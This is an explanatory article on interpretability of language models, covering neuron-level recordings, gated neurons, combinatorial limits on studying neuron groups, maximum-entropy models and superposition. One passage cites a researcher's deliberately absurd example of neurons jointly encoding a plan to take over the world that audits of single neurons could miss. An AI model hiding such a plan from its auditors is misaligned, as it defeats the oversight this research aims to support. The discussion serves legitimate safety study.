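# Recording every neuron of a neural network: why the result is hard to interpret and whether automated pattern-finding helps

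## What is recorded when every neuron is recorded?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit the examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that engineers know the hardware, the sequence of calculations and the training goal, yet fail to predict from these much of what the finished model can do. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how the calculations produce these abilities.

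A neural network runs on ordinary computer hardware, so researchers can easily save every intermediate number exactly, for as many inputs as they like. Recording every neuron means saving one group of these numbers, and a brief description of how a language model works will explain which ones.

### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The splits within a word don't have to match its grammatical parts. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291.

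The model first replaces each identifier with the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list is 1,600 numbers long. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum. Each later stage takes its input from the current list at that token's position, computes something, and adds the result back into the list. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever one stage adds stays there until another stage adds something that cancels it.

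The stages come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and GPT-2 XL has 48 pairs. Researchers use "layer" for both the pair and either half of it. Attention moves information between positions. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can bring that information to the position of "bat". The list of numbers there may then lose information related to the animal. In models that write text, attention draws only on tokens that have already appeared. The MLP layer processes each position separately, including any information attention has brought there. The neurons are in the middle of the MLP layer.

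After the last pair, a final set of weights converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The program uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### What a single neuron computes

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one unit in the middle of an MLP layer whose output is a single number, called its activation. Each neuron runs at every position with the same weights, so it produces one activation per token.

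In GPT-2, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a function that brings negative values close to zero. Most newer models use a gated design instead. Noam Shazeer proposed the most common version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the calculation for one such neuron. Call the residual stream at one position x, after a routine rescaling. The neuron has three fixed lists of weights, each as long as x: gate weights g, input weights u and output weights d. It multiplies x by g, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives the sum g · x. It does the same with u. Then:

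activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

amount added to the residual stream = activation × d

The gate is the function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves a large positive number almost unchanged, shrinks a large negative one to almost zero, and never falls below about −0.28. If the gate sum is 3 and the input sum is 2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 2.86 × 2 ≈ 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output list to the stream. If the gate sum is −3 instead, the activation is only about −0.28, and the neuron adds almost nothing.

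The list d is the same for every text, and only the amount of it added to the stream varies. All the neurons in a layer add their contributions at once, so the stream receives the sum. The gated design needs three sets of weights instead of the older design's two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third to compare the two fairly.

### Why the two signs count separately

The neuron applies a nonlinear function only to the gate sum. The input sum, u · x, enters the product unchanged and can be negative. With a gate sum of 3 and an input sum of −2, the neuron in the example has an activation of −5.7 and subtracts from the stream exactly what it added before.

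Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate weights match the expectation that a verb comes next, and whose input and output weights both match the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the stream further in whichever direction it already leans, towards "review" or away from it. The same neuron therefore makes the word more likely in some texts and less likely in others.

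Researchers therefore study each sign separately and call it a pole. Averaging over all texts would let positive and negative activations cancel, and a list of the texts with the highest activations would miss the negative ones. Tigges and colleagues examined the two extremes separately and found that neurons exert most of their influence on later layers above the 97th percentile of their activations at the positive end and below the 3rd at the negative end. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes estimates from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, that are shares of "neuron poles" rather than of neurons.

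Which pole is positive is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both u and d reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's effect on the stream unchanged. The sign of an activation therefore doesn't indicate whether something is present or absent. In GPT-2, a neuron has only one strong pole because the activation function cuts off the negative side.

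### Three meanings of "over time"

A brain recording has one time axis, clock time. For a language model, "activity over time" can mean activity across layers, across tokens or across training, and each gives a different kind of record.

Within one forward pass, depth plays the role of time. The stream at a given position passes through the first pair of layers, then the second, and information can appear and fade as it goes. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues tried to tell true statements from false ones by applying a simple classifier to the activity at each layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The classifier worked best on the middle layers. In later layers, the information had either disappeared or taken a form that the classifier could not detect.

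Across tokens, time is measured by position in the text. Each new token adds a set of activations, and the earlier sets do not change because attention reaches only backwards. Some behaviour is visible only across tokens. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". They found activity connected with "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had produced any of the next line, which would end with that word.

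The weights change during training. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", later came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To see these changes, researchers need copies of the network saved at intervals, and each copy is in effect another network to record.

### How big the recording is

An ordinary recording of one finished model is a table with a column for every neuron, across all layers, and a row for every token. OpenAI put the number of neurons in GPT-2 at 307,200 when it published AI-written explanations for all of them in 2023. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) makes clear that this figure is for GPT-2 XL. That version has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons each, which gives the total. Each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers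 (1,600), a ratio that Elhage and colleagues call typical.

At two bytes per activation, one token takes 614,400 bytes, or about 0.6 megabytes. A million tokens, the length of several novels, take 614 gigabytes. Ten billion tokens, the size of the text collection that Tigges and colleagues used as their reference for how strongly neurons fire, would take about 6.1 petabytes. A token identifier also fits in two bytes, so the text itself would take only 20 gigabytes. The recording is 307,200 times as large because it stores one activation per neuron for every token.

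Projects of this size exist. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly 1.13 petabytes) from Google's Gemma 2 models. Activations for eight billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes, at four bytes per number. For the successor project, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes. Neither figure should be taken as the size of a complete neuron recording. The first project saved the attention outputs, the residual stream and the summed output of each MLP layer, but not the activations of the individual neurons that feed into that sum, which are several times more numerous than the values in the summed output.

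Storage costs money but is hardly a barrier, because the whole recording can be recomputed from the text and the weights. Lieberum and colleagues kept their recording for reuse, since they estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. *Llama Scope* (2024), which studied Llama-3.1-8B, instead generated activations in batches and discarded them after use, because every 2 bytes of text produced 8 kilobytes of activations.

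In many recent models, not every neuron runs for every token. Tigges and colleagues worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many blocks of neurons and only a few blocks run for any given token. The other blocks produce no activations, so their entries in the table are blank. The table also doesn't show which positions exchanged information through attention. Researchers who want that information must save it too or run the model again.

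### The contrast with recording a brain

Such a table is more complete than anything neuroscientists can record from a human or mouse brain. Functional MRI, the usual way to image a working human brain, divides it into cubes of typically 27 cubic millimetres, and Keller and Eisenmann note that each cube averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes can pick out single cells, but only some of them. The International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, has recorded single neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, according to Technology Networks' *The Majority of Neurons May Not Have One Job* (2026), and that is an exceptionally broad survey.

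In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the advantages of studying artificial neural networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every neuron for any number of inputs without recording noise, and the neurons do not tire or change between sessions. Different machines may round the last digits differently, but this is a far smaller problem than those of laboratory recording. Researchers also know which neurons connect, and the weights give the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists work hard to map which cells connect, and even a finished map would not include that information. Any laboratory can also study the same neuron. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all knew unit 447 in layer 4c of the image model InceptionV1 as a car detector.

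Researchers can also switch off a neuron, or force it to a chosen value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. In a report on deleting neurons from image networks, Google DeepMind (2018) observed that neuroscientists do similar experiments but cannot reach the same precision. The scale has no counterpart in biology either. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of one language model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

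### What the numbers leave open

A complete, exact and repeatable record of every neuron does not by itself explain what the network is doing. One problem is the amount of data. OpenAI remarked in 2023 that having people inspect neurons by hand does not scale, and today's leading models have millions of them. More computers could handle the volume, but interpreting each activation is harder. If a neuron in layer 31 has an activation of 5.7, the record shows its exact cause, the two sums, and its exact effect, 5.7 times a known list of numbers, but not what the 5.7 was for. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and later layers receive only the total in the stream, never one neuron's contribution by itself. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons add into 1,600 numbers, 192 neurons for each, and the possible combinations far outnumber the neurons.

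## Why is it not enough to study each neuron separately?

The neurons of a language model do not work independently, and some of what they do jointly cannot be seen in the activations of any one of them, however many texts the recording covers. Researchers therefore cannot fully explain the network by explaining each neuron and then putting the explanations together.

### How neurons depend on one another

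Each of the 6,400 neurons in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL computes a weighted sum of the same 1,600 numbers from the residual stream, so a change in the stream shifts thousands of these sums at once.

A neuron's effect on later layers also depends on what other neurons add to the stream. Neurons in layers 11 to 48, for example, receive the output of a layer 10 neuron only as part of the total.

Language models can use many neurons together to recall a fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons before a language model got a fact wrong.

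Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses an imaginary code to show how neurons can represent concepts jointly. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who watches only neuron 1 and sees it fire can rule out "bread" but can't tell "cat" from "chair". With one concept per pair, 10,000 neurons could in principle label almost 50 million concepts. The hypothesis that real networks store concepts in a similar, overlapping way is called superposition.

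### An output that neither neuron predicts

In the cat and chair code, each neuron gives at least part of the answer. In other arrangements a single neuron gives none of it. The standard example is XOR, short for "exclusive or". The output is on when exactly one of two neurons is on, and off when both are on or both are off. Suppose that neurons A and B are each on for half of all tokens, and that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. The four combinations are then equally common:

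| Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | off |

The output is on half the time whether A is on or off, and the same is true of B.

Information theory expresses this in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an output that is on half the time is 1 bit. The information that a neuron carries about the output is the amount by which knowing the neuron reduces that uncertainty:

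information in A alone = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

information in B alone = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

information in A and B together = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Someone with perfect recordings of neurons A and B side by side could predict the output every time, but either recording alone would not help, no matter how many tokens it covered.

A language model can compute XOR of two neurons, A and B, with a single SwiGLU neuron, which applies the Swish function to its gate sum and multiplies the result by its input sum. Suppose the gate sum is +1 when A is on and −1 when A is off, and the input sum depends on B in the same way. Swish(1) is about 0.73 and Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so the activation is about 0.73 when both neurons are on, 0.27 when both are off, −0.73 when only A is on, and −0.27 when only B is on. It is negative exactly when A and B differ. This proves that the arrangement is possible, but not that trained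 models use it often.

The example extends to larger groups. Suppose the output is on when an odd number of k neurons are on, and each neuron is again on half the time, independently of the rest. All k neurons together determine the output, but any k − 1 of them carry zero bits of information about it. If k is four, a researcher could examine every neuron, every pair and every triple in the group and find no relation to the output.

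Researchers can change neurons as well as record them, which reveals XOR immediately because flipping A always flips the output. But changing neurons one at a time fails when one neuron can back up another. Suppose the output is on if either A or B is on, and both are on. Switching off A has no effect because B is still on, and vice versa, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Such backups would explain why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to disturb a fact, but so would many small contributions that add up.

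### How many combinations there are

The obvious remedy is to test neurons in groups. The *Neuron Persona Library*, which covers every neuron of one model separately, gives a sense of how much work that would take. The model, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each. The library's makers do not give their names on its site, where they credit Sauers's single-neuron experiments as their inspiration.

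The researchers pushed a neuron up or down by adding a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream or subtracting it. When they pushed neuron 271 of layer 7 up, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a smallpox virus. If a push made the reply incoherent, they tried again with a weaker one, up to three times. The 884,736 pushes produced 1,891,603 replies in all. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels.

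Repeating the exercise for larger groups of neurons would take far more trials. A set of n neurons contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Each pair has four possible combinations of signs (both up, both down, and two mixed), and each triple has eight.

| Neurons pushed at once | Number of trials | For 442,368 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2n | 884,736 |
| Two | 4 × n(n − 1)/2 | about 391 billion |
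| Three | 8 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | about 115 quadrillion |

Testing every pair of neurons takes n − 1 times as many trials as testing each neuron separately, where n is the number of neurons. If testing them separately took one day, testing the pairs would take about 1,200 years, even for just one question and one strength of push.

Even the completed pairs would leave much unknown. At the starting strength, each push was 1.25 times the typical magnitude of the entire residual stream at that layer, so the replies show what happens when one neuron's output list overwhelms everything else. This is far from how neurons combine on ordinary text. The replies are also somewhat unstable. Under strong pushes, about a third changed when the makers grouped the computations differently, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted in a rerun with three groupings.

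In a follow-up, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen applied the method to pairs of neurons in Talkie, a language model whose training text all dates from before 1931. Talkie has 547,840 neurons, which form about 150 billion pairs. Breen tested 813 pairs, roughly one in 185 million, in 1,668 trials. Codex, an AI coding agent, then picked out the most surprising and readable replies, so the published examples show some possible effects of changing two neurons together but not how common those effects are.

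Researchers who record a network without changing its activity also have too many possible patterns to examine one by one. A group of k neurons that can each be on or off has 2^k possible patterns. Ten neurons have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. At 34 neurons, the number passes 17 billion, so a recording of ten billion tokens cannot contain every pattern even once. At 300 neurons, there are more patterns than atoms in the observable universe. If researchers instead count each neuron as strongly positive, strongly negative or near zero, the number rises to 3^k. No increase in computing power will let researchers examine every pattern for a whole layer.

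### How hard it is to find a circuit

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. A thousand names can be arranged in more orders than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try every order. There might be a similar shortcut for finding the neurons that matter.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether such shortcuts exist. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. The paper turns researchers' questions about circuits into precise mathematical problems and works out how the computing time needed to solve them grows with the size of the network.

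One such task, finding the smallest part of the network that gives the same output as the whole on one chosen input, is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the time growing explosively with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the small part has to match the whole network on all inputs, the problem falls into a class believed to be even harder. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard.

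Many of the problems remain intractable even when researchers assume that features such as the network's depth are small. Several remain intractable even when researchers accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or a method that gives the right answer only with high probability.

Some easier searches are fast. A program can quickly find every neuron that fires for one given set of inputs and not for another by checking the neurons one by one. It can also quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one indispensable neuron. Suppose the program removes the neurons in a fixed order. The whole network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some step removing a single neuron makes the output wrong. By testing the midpoint of the order, then the midpoint of a half that must contain such a step, and so on, the program can find one among 442,368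 neurons in about 19 tests. The circuit left just before that step may still include many neurons that do nothing useful.

These theorems have limited implications for real language models. Adolfi and colleagues proved them for multilayer perceptrons, not for whole transformers. The hardness results also concern the worst case. They mean that any fast method must fail on some networks, but those may be artificial ones whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, which training might never produce. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have structure that makes the search easier.

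### What structure could save

Some facts about joint activity take little computation to find. The covariance of two neurons measures whether their activations tend to rise and fall together. A layer of 6,400 neurons has 6,400 × 6,399 / 2, or about 20.5 million, pairs, and storing one covariance per pair at four bytes each takes 82 megabytes. Computing them over a million tokens requires about 20 trillion multiplications, which one modern graphics processor can do in seconds. All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, which is a large but manageable number.

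*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models, pair by pair, over 100 million tokens. The models' training had started from different random numbers, and between 1% and 5% of the neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Measuring how every pair behaves on ordinary text is feasible because one pass over the text supplies data on all the pairs at once. Pushing every pair is not feasible, since each push needs its own run of the model.

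However, covariances don't capture every relationship. In the XOR example, no two of A, B and the output are correlated, so a table of covariances would not show that the three are connected.

The 2^k patterns in the counting argument are those that k neurons could produce if each varied independently. Studying neurons separately is not enough because they depend on one another, and entropy measures this dependence more generally than covariances do. If ten neurons are each on half the time and vary independently, all 1,024 patterns are equally common, and recording the group takes 10 bits per token. If the ten always switch together, only two patterns occur, and 1 bit is enough. The sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group is called the multi-information, which is 9 bits in the second case. The stronger the dependence between neurons, the less one learns from studying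 each separately and the shorter the description of the group can be.

The architecture makes neurons partly dependent on one another even before training. In GPT-2 XL, the 6,400 sums in a layer are all computed from the same 1,600 numbers, so 1,600 suitably chosen sums determine the other 4,800. Each neuron's threshold divides the space of possible residual streams into an "on" side and an "off" side. In 1,600 dimensions, 6,400 such cuts create at most about 2^5,192 regions, each corresponding to one on/off pattern. That is vastly fewer than the 2^6,400 patterns that independent neurons could produce, but still far too many to examine. Any further reduction has to come from what the network has learned and from the text it receives. Ten billion tokens can produce at most ten billion patterns, or about 2^33, and many of those may be variants of a few basic patterns.

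### Whether pairs explain larger groups

Neuroscientists have measured how much structure there is in groups of real nerve cells. Their main tool is the pairwise maximum entropy model. It starts from two kinds of measurement: how often each cell fires, and how often each pair fires together. Many probability distributions over the 2^N patterns of N cells agree with those measurements, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond them. Writing σ_i = 1 if cell i fires and 0 if it doesn't, the result has the form:

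P(σ_1, …, σ_N) = (1/Z) × exp( Σ h_i σ_i + Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j )

Each h_i adjusts the firing rate of one cell, each J_ij adjusts how often one pair fires together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In 2006, Elad Schneidman and colleagues fitted such models to small groups of cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The correlations between pairs of cells were weak, but the models predicted the frequencies of whole patterns well. If the models also worked for large groups, 7,260 numbers would be enough to describe the patterns of 120 cells, whereas a full list of patterns has about 10^36 entries.

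In *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009) argued that a pairwise model's success on small groups of cells is no evidence about how it will do on large ones. They scored the model by dividing its distance from the true distribution by the corresponding distance for a model that treats the cells as independent. A score of 0 means the pairwise model matches the true distribution exactly, and a score of 1 means it is no better than the independent model. They showed mathematically that in small groups the score always starts near 0 and rises in proportion to the number of cells, whatever the true distribution is. When few cells fire at once, three or more rarely fire together, so a pairwise model has little to get wrong.

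The score becomes informative only when the group is large enough that the number of cells, multiplied by the chance that a cell fires in a given time window, exceeds about 1. If that chance is 1 in 100, a study needs well over 100 cells. Most of the systems researchers had studied by 2009 were below this threshold. Shortening the time window makes the model fit better, but only because fewer cells fire in each window. Very short windows also make it unreasonable to ignore the links between one window and the next.

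Later recordings support the warning, but they also give some support to the pairwise approach. Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, tested recordings from four kinds of cortex and confirmed that the models do very well on groups of fewer than 20 neurons, as expected from the 2009 argument. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, recorded up to 120 cells in the salamander retina during films of natural scenes. From about 40 cells upwards, pairwise models were no longer enough, and they had to add a term for the total number of cells firing at once. This term takes only about one more number per cell, so their description was still tiny compared with the list of patterns.

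Pairwise models can also make badly wrong predictions. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* (Rostami, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2017) reports that for some population sizes, a model fitted to real recordings would predict moments when 90% of the neurons fire within a few milliseconds, which is not how real brain tissue behaves.

Shared input is one cause of these failures that is relevant to transformers. In *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, Leen and Shea-Brown (2015) studied model nerve cells that received the same fluctuating input. This input alone produced strong correlations among larger groups of cells, which no model built from pairs could capture. The neurons in an MLP layer also share an input, so their activity may well be correlated in the same way. But a shared input is a simple explanation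 for such correlations, and someone who knows the input doesn't need to list its effects on every pair and triple of neurons. In a transformer, researchers can record this input in full, because it is the residual stream.

The warning about small groups applies even more strongly to language models. Suppose we count a neuron as on when its activation is in its highest 3% or lowest 3%, where earlier research found most of its influence. Each neuron is then on 6% of the time, which puts the turning point at about 17 neurons. One layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, of which an average of 384 are on for each token. If we showed that pairs explain the behaviour of ten neurons, we could therefore conclude almost nothing about the layer.

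### Ordinary behaviour and guarantees

Researchers cannot search every combination of neurons, and small groups are a poor guide to large ones. Whether they can do without an exhaustive search depends on how much structure the trained network has, which only measurement can establish. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to disturb a fact, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. In those cases, the explanation has many parts, but a person can still understand them, and looking at single neurons is a sensible way to begin.

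It is harder to guarantee that a network contains nothing dangerous. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Hindustan Times that people may understand some of what a neuron does but not all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects is also part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. If the two never fire together in the recorded texts, researchers won't find the combination in the descriptions of the neurons or in their covariance. A search that relies on structure will find it only if the combination follows the same patterns as the rest of the network.

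## Does one neuron stand for one concept?

Nanda's neuron for pointed objects is a real neuron, unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image model Google built in 2014. For years, researchers thought of it as a neuron for cats and cars. They call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

The usefulness of a neuron-by-neuron record depends on how many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for several concepts. If nearly every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could label the 307,200 columns of the GPT-2 XL recording and read each row as a list of the concepts present at that token. But if most neurons are polysemantic, the labels are ambiguous until someone separates the meanings. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that much of the field had been wrong to believe that neurons were too mixed to interpret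 individually.

### What it takes to show that a neuron has one meaning

A few matching pictures are weak evidence of what a neuron does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, offered seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Each of these neurons responds to curved edges in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels.

The researchers used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and the resulting images showed curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most also contained curves at the expected angle. The neuron responded to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started firing. The weights leading into the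 neuron formed a recognisable procedure for finding curves, and the later neurons that used its output detected shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a replacement neuron by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

Even this did not rule out that the neurons also fire for something else that is rare. Nobody could do the same work by hand for 307,200 neurons, so surveys of whole models have to rely on less thorough checks.

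### The neuron for cats and cars

Unit 4e:55, by contrast, fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced images of eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

Neurons with several meanings make it much harder to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible links between meanings, and researchers can't examine those links individually.

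Superposition is the proposed explanation for why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Under this explanation, a network stores features across overlapping sets of neurons, which lets it hold more features than it has neurons. A neuron that takes part in several features then responds to each of them, even when they are unrelated.

Language models also seemed to have neurons that respond to unrelated things. In a small model that Anthropic researchers studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

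Other evidence against explaining a network through single neurons comes from AlexNet, an image model from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Explanations based on principal components reflected more of what the network does than those based on neurons, and were easier to understand.

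### A toy model of superposition

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that a network can learn superposition during ordinary training. They used a network small enough that they could choose its features and see what happened to each one.

The network receives n numbers, x_1 to x_n, each giving the strength of one feature. It has to squeeze them into a shorter list, h, of only m numbers, and then rebuild the original list:

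h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature. Column W_i is the direction that represents feature i in the short list. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction that it used to write it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and b contains one adjustable constant per feature. Training reduces the average of this error over many inputs:

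L = Σ I_i × (x_i − x′_i)²

I_i is the importance of feature i, which the researchers set. Putting the first two equations together gives the network's reading of a single feature:

x′_i = ReLU( |W_i|² × x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) × x_j + b_i ), where the sum covers every other feature j

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference from the other features. A feature adds no interference if its direction is at right angles to W_i. In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features must have some interference.

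Whether training leads to this depends on how sparse the features are. The researchers made each feature zero with probability S, and otherwise gave it a random strength between 0 and 1. They then trained networks to compress five features into two numbers. When all five features were always present (S = 0), the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At S = 0.8, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they had no way to remove the interference.

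### Five features in two numbers

The pentagon is simple enough to work through by hand. Call the features A to E and give each direction a length of 1:

| Feature | First number in h | Second number in h |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so their directions overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Non-neighbouring corners are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81.

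Suppose only A is on, at full strength. Before the last step, the network's values are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. If b is −0.31 for every feature, adding it lowers A to 0.69 and B and E to zero, and ReLU then sets the negative values for C and D to zero. Making all the directions about 1.2 times as long, and adjusting b to match, brings A back to 1. The network has then identified which of the five features is on from only two numbers.

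The network makes errors when two features that are not neighbours occur together. If A and C are both on, their directions add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly towards B. The network's readings are 0.62 for B and 0.19 each for A and C. After it subtracts 0.31 from each, only B stays above zero, so it outputs B, which is absent, and misses A and C. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same confusion in a scheme that stores five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

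Sparsity makes these mistakes rare. If each of the five features is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% if each is on a tenth of the time, and to 0.1% if each is on a hundredth of the time. When features are ten times rarer, each is ten times less useful to store, but any two coincide a hundred times less often. Below some frequency, the benefit of storing an extra feature outweighs the occasional errors.

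A real model has room for far more features. Two random directions in the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's residual stream typically overlap by only about 1/√1,600, or 0.025. If 100 features with random directions are on at once at full strength, their combined interference on any other feature is typically about √100 × 0.025 = 0.25, well below a full-strength signal of 1. The stream could hold many more than 1,600 features if only a small share of them are on at any one token.

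### Why superposition would make the record misleading

Suppose the two numbers in the pentagon are the activations of two neurons, and a researcher studies only the first. An activation of −0.81 could mean C or D. An activation of 0.31 could mean B, E or a faint A. The inputs with the highest activations would all contain A, so the researcher might label the neuron "A" and miss that it also helps represent the other four features. Also recording the second neuron would remove much of the ambiguity, but only for someone who already knows the five directions, which the recording does not provide.

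The toy model proves that superposition can happen, but it is weaker evidence about the neurons of real networks. Rotating the pentagon changes the numbers in the table but none of the overlaps, so the rotated network works equally well. Nothing in the toy model favors one feature per number. In that respect, its short list is more like a residual stream than an MLP layer. Each neuron in an MLP layer applies its own nonlinear function, so training can favor matching concepts to single neurons.

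A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that there is superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, and that superposition is one possible explanation of it. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. Feature A raises both neurons by 0.71, while feature B raises the first by 0.71 and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. Yet the two features' directions are at right angles, and the network has as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition.

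### The V-shape explanation

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejects an explanation he helped to propose six years earlier, that superposition made neurons in early models seem so confusing. He also claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in modern models. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata returned to the images for unit 4e:55 and asked what one thing they might all show. Within seconds, he saw a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI…*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. Cammarata found more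 than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

*Zoom In* describes an earlier discovery of this kind. Some neurons in InceptionV1 confused researchers until they realised that the neurons detect fine detail on one side of an area and coarse patterns on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The neurons had one meaning, but it was not one that a person would think of first.

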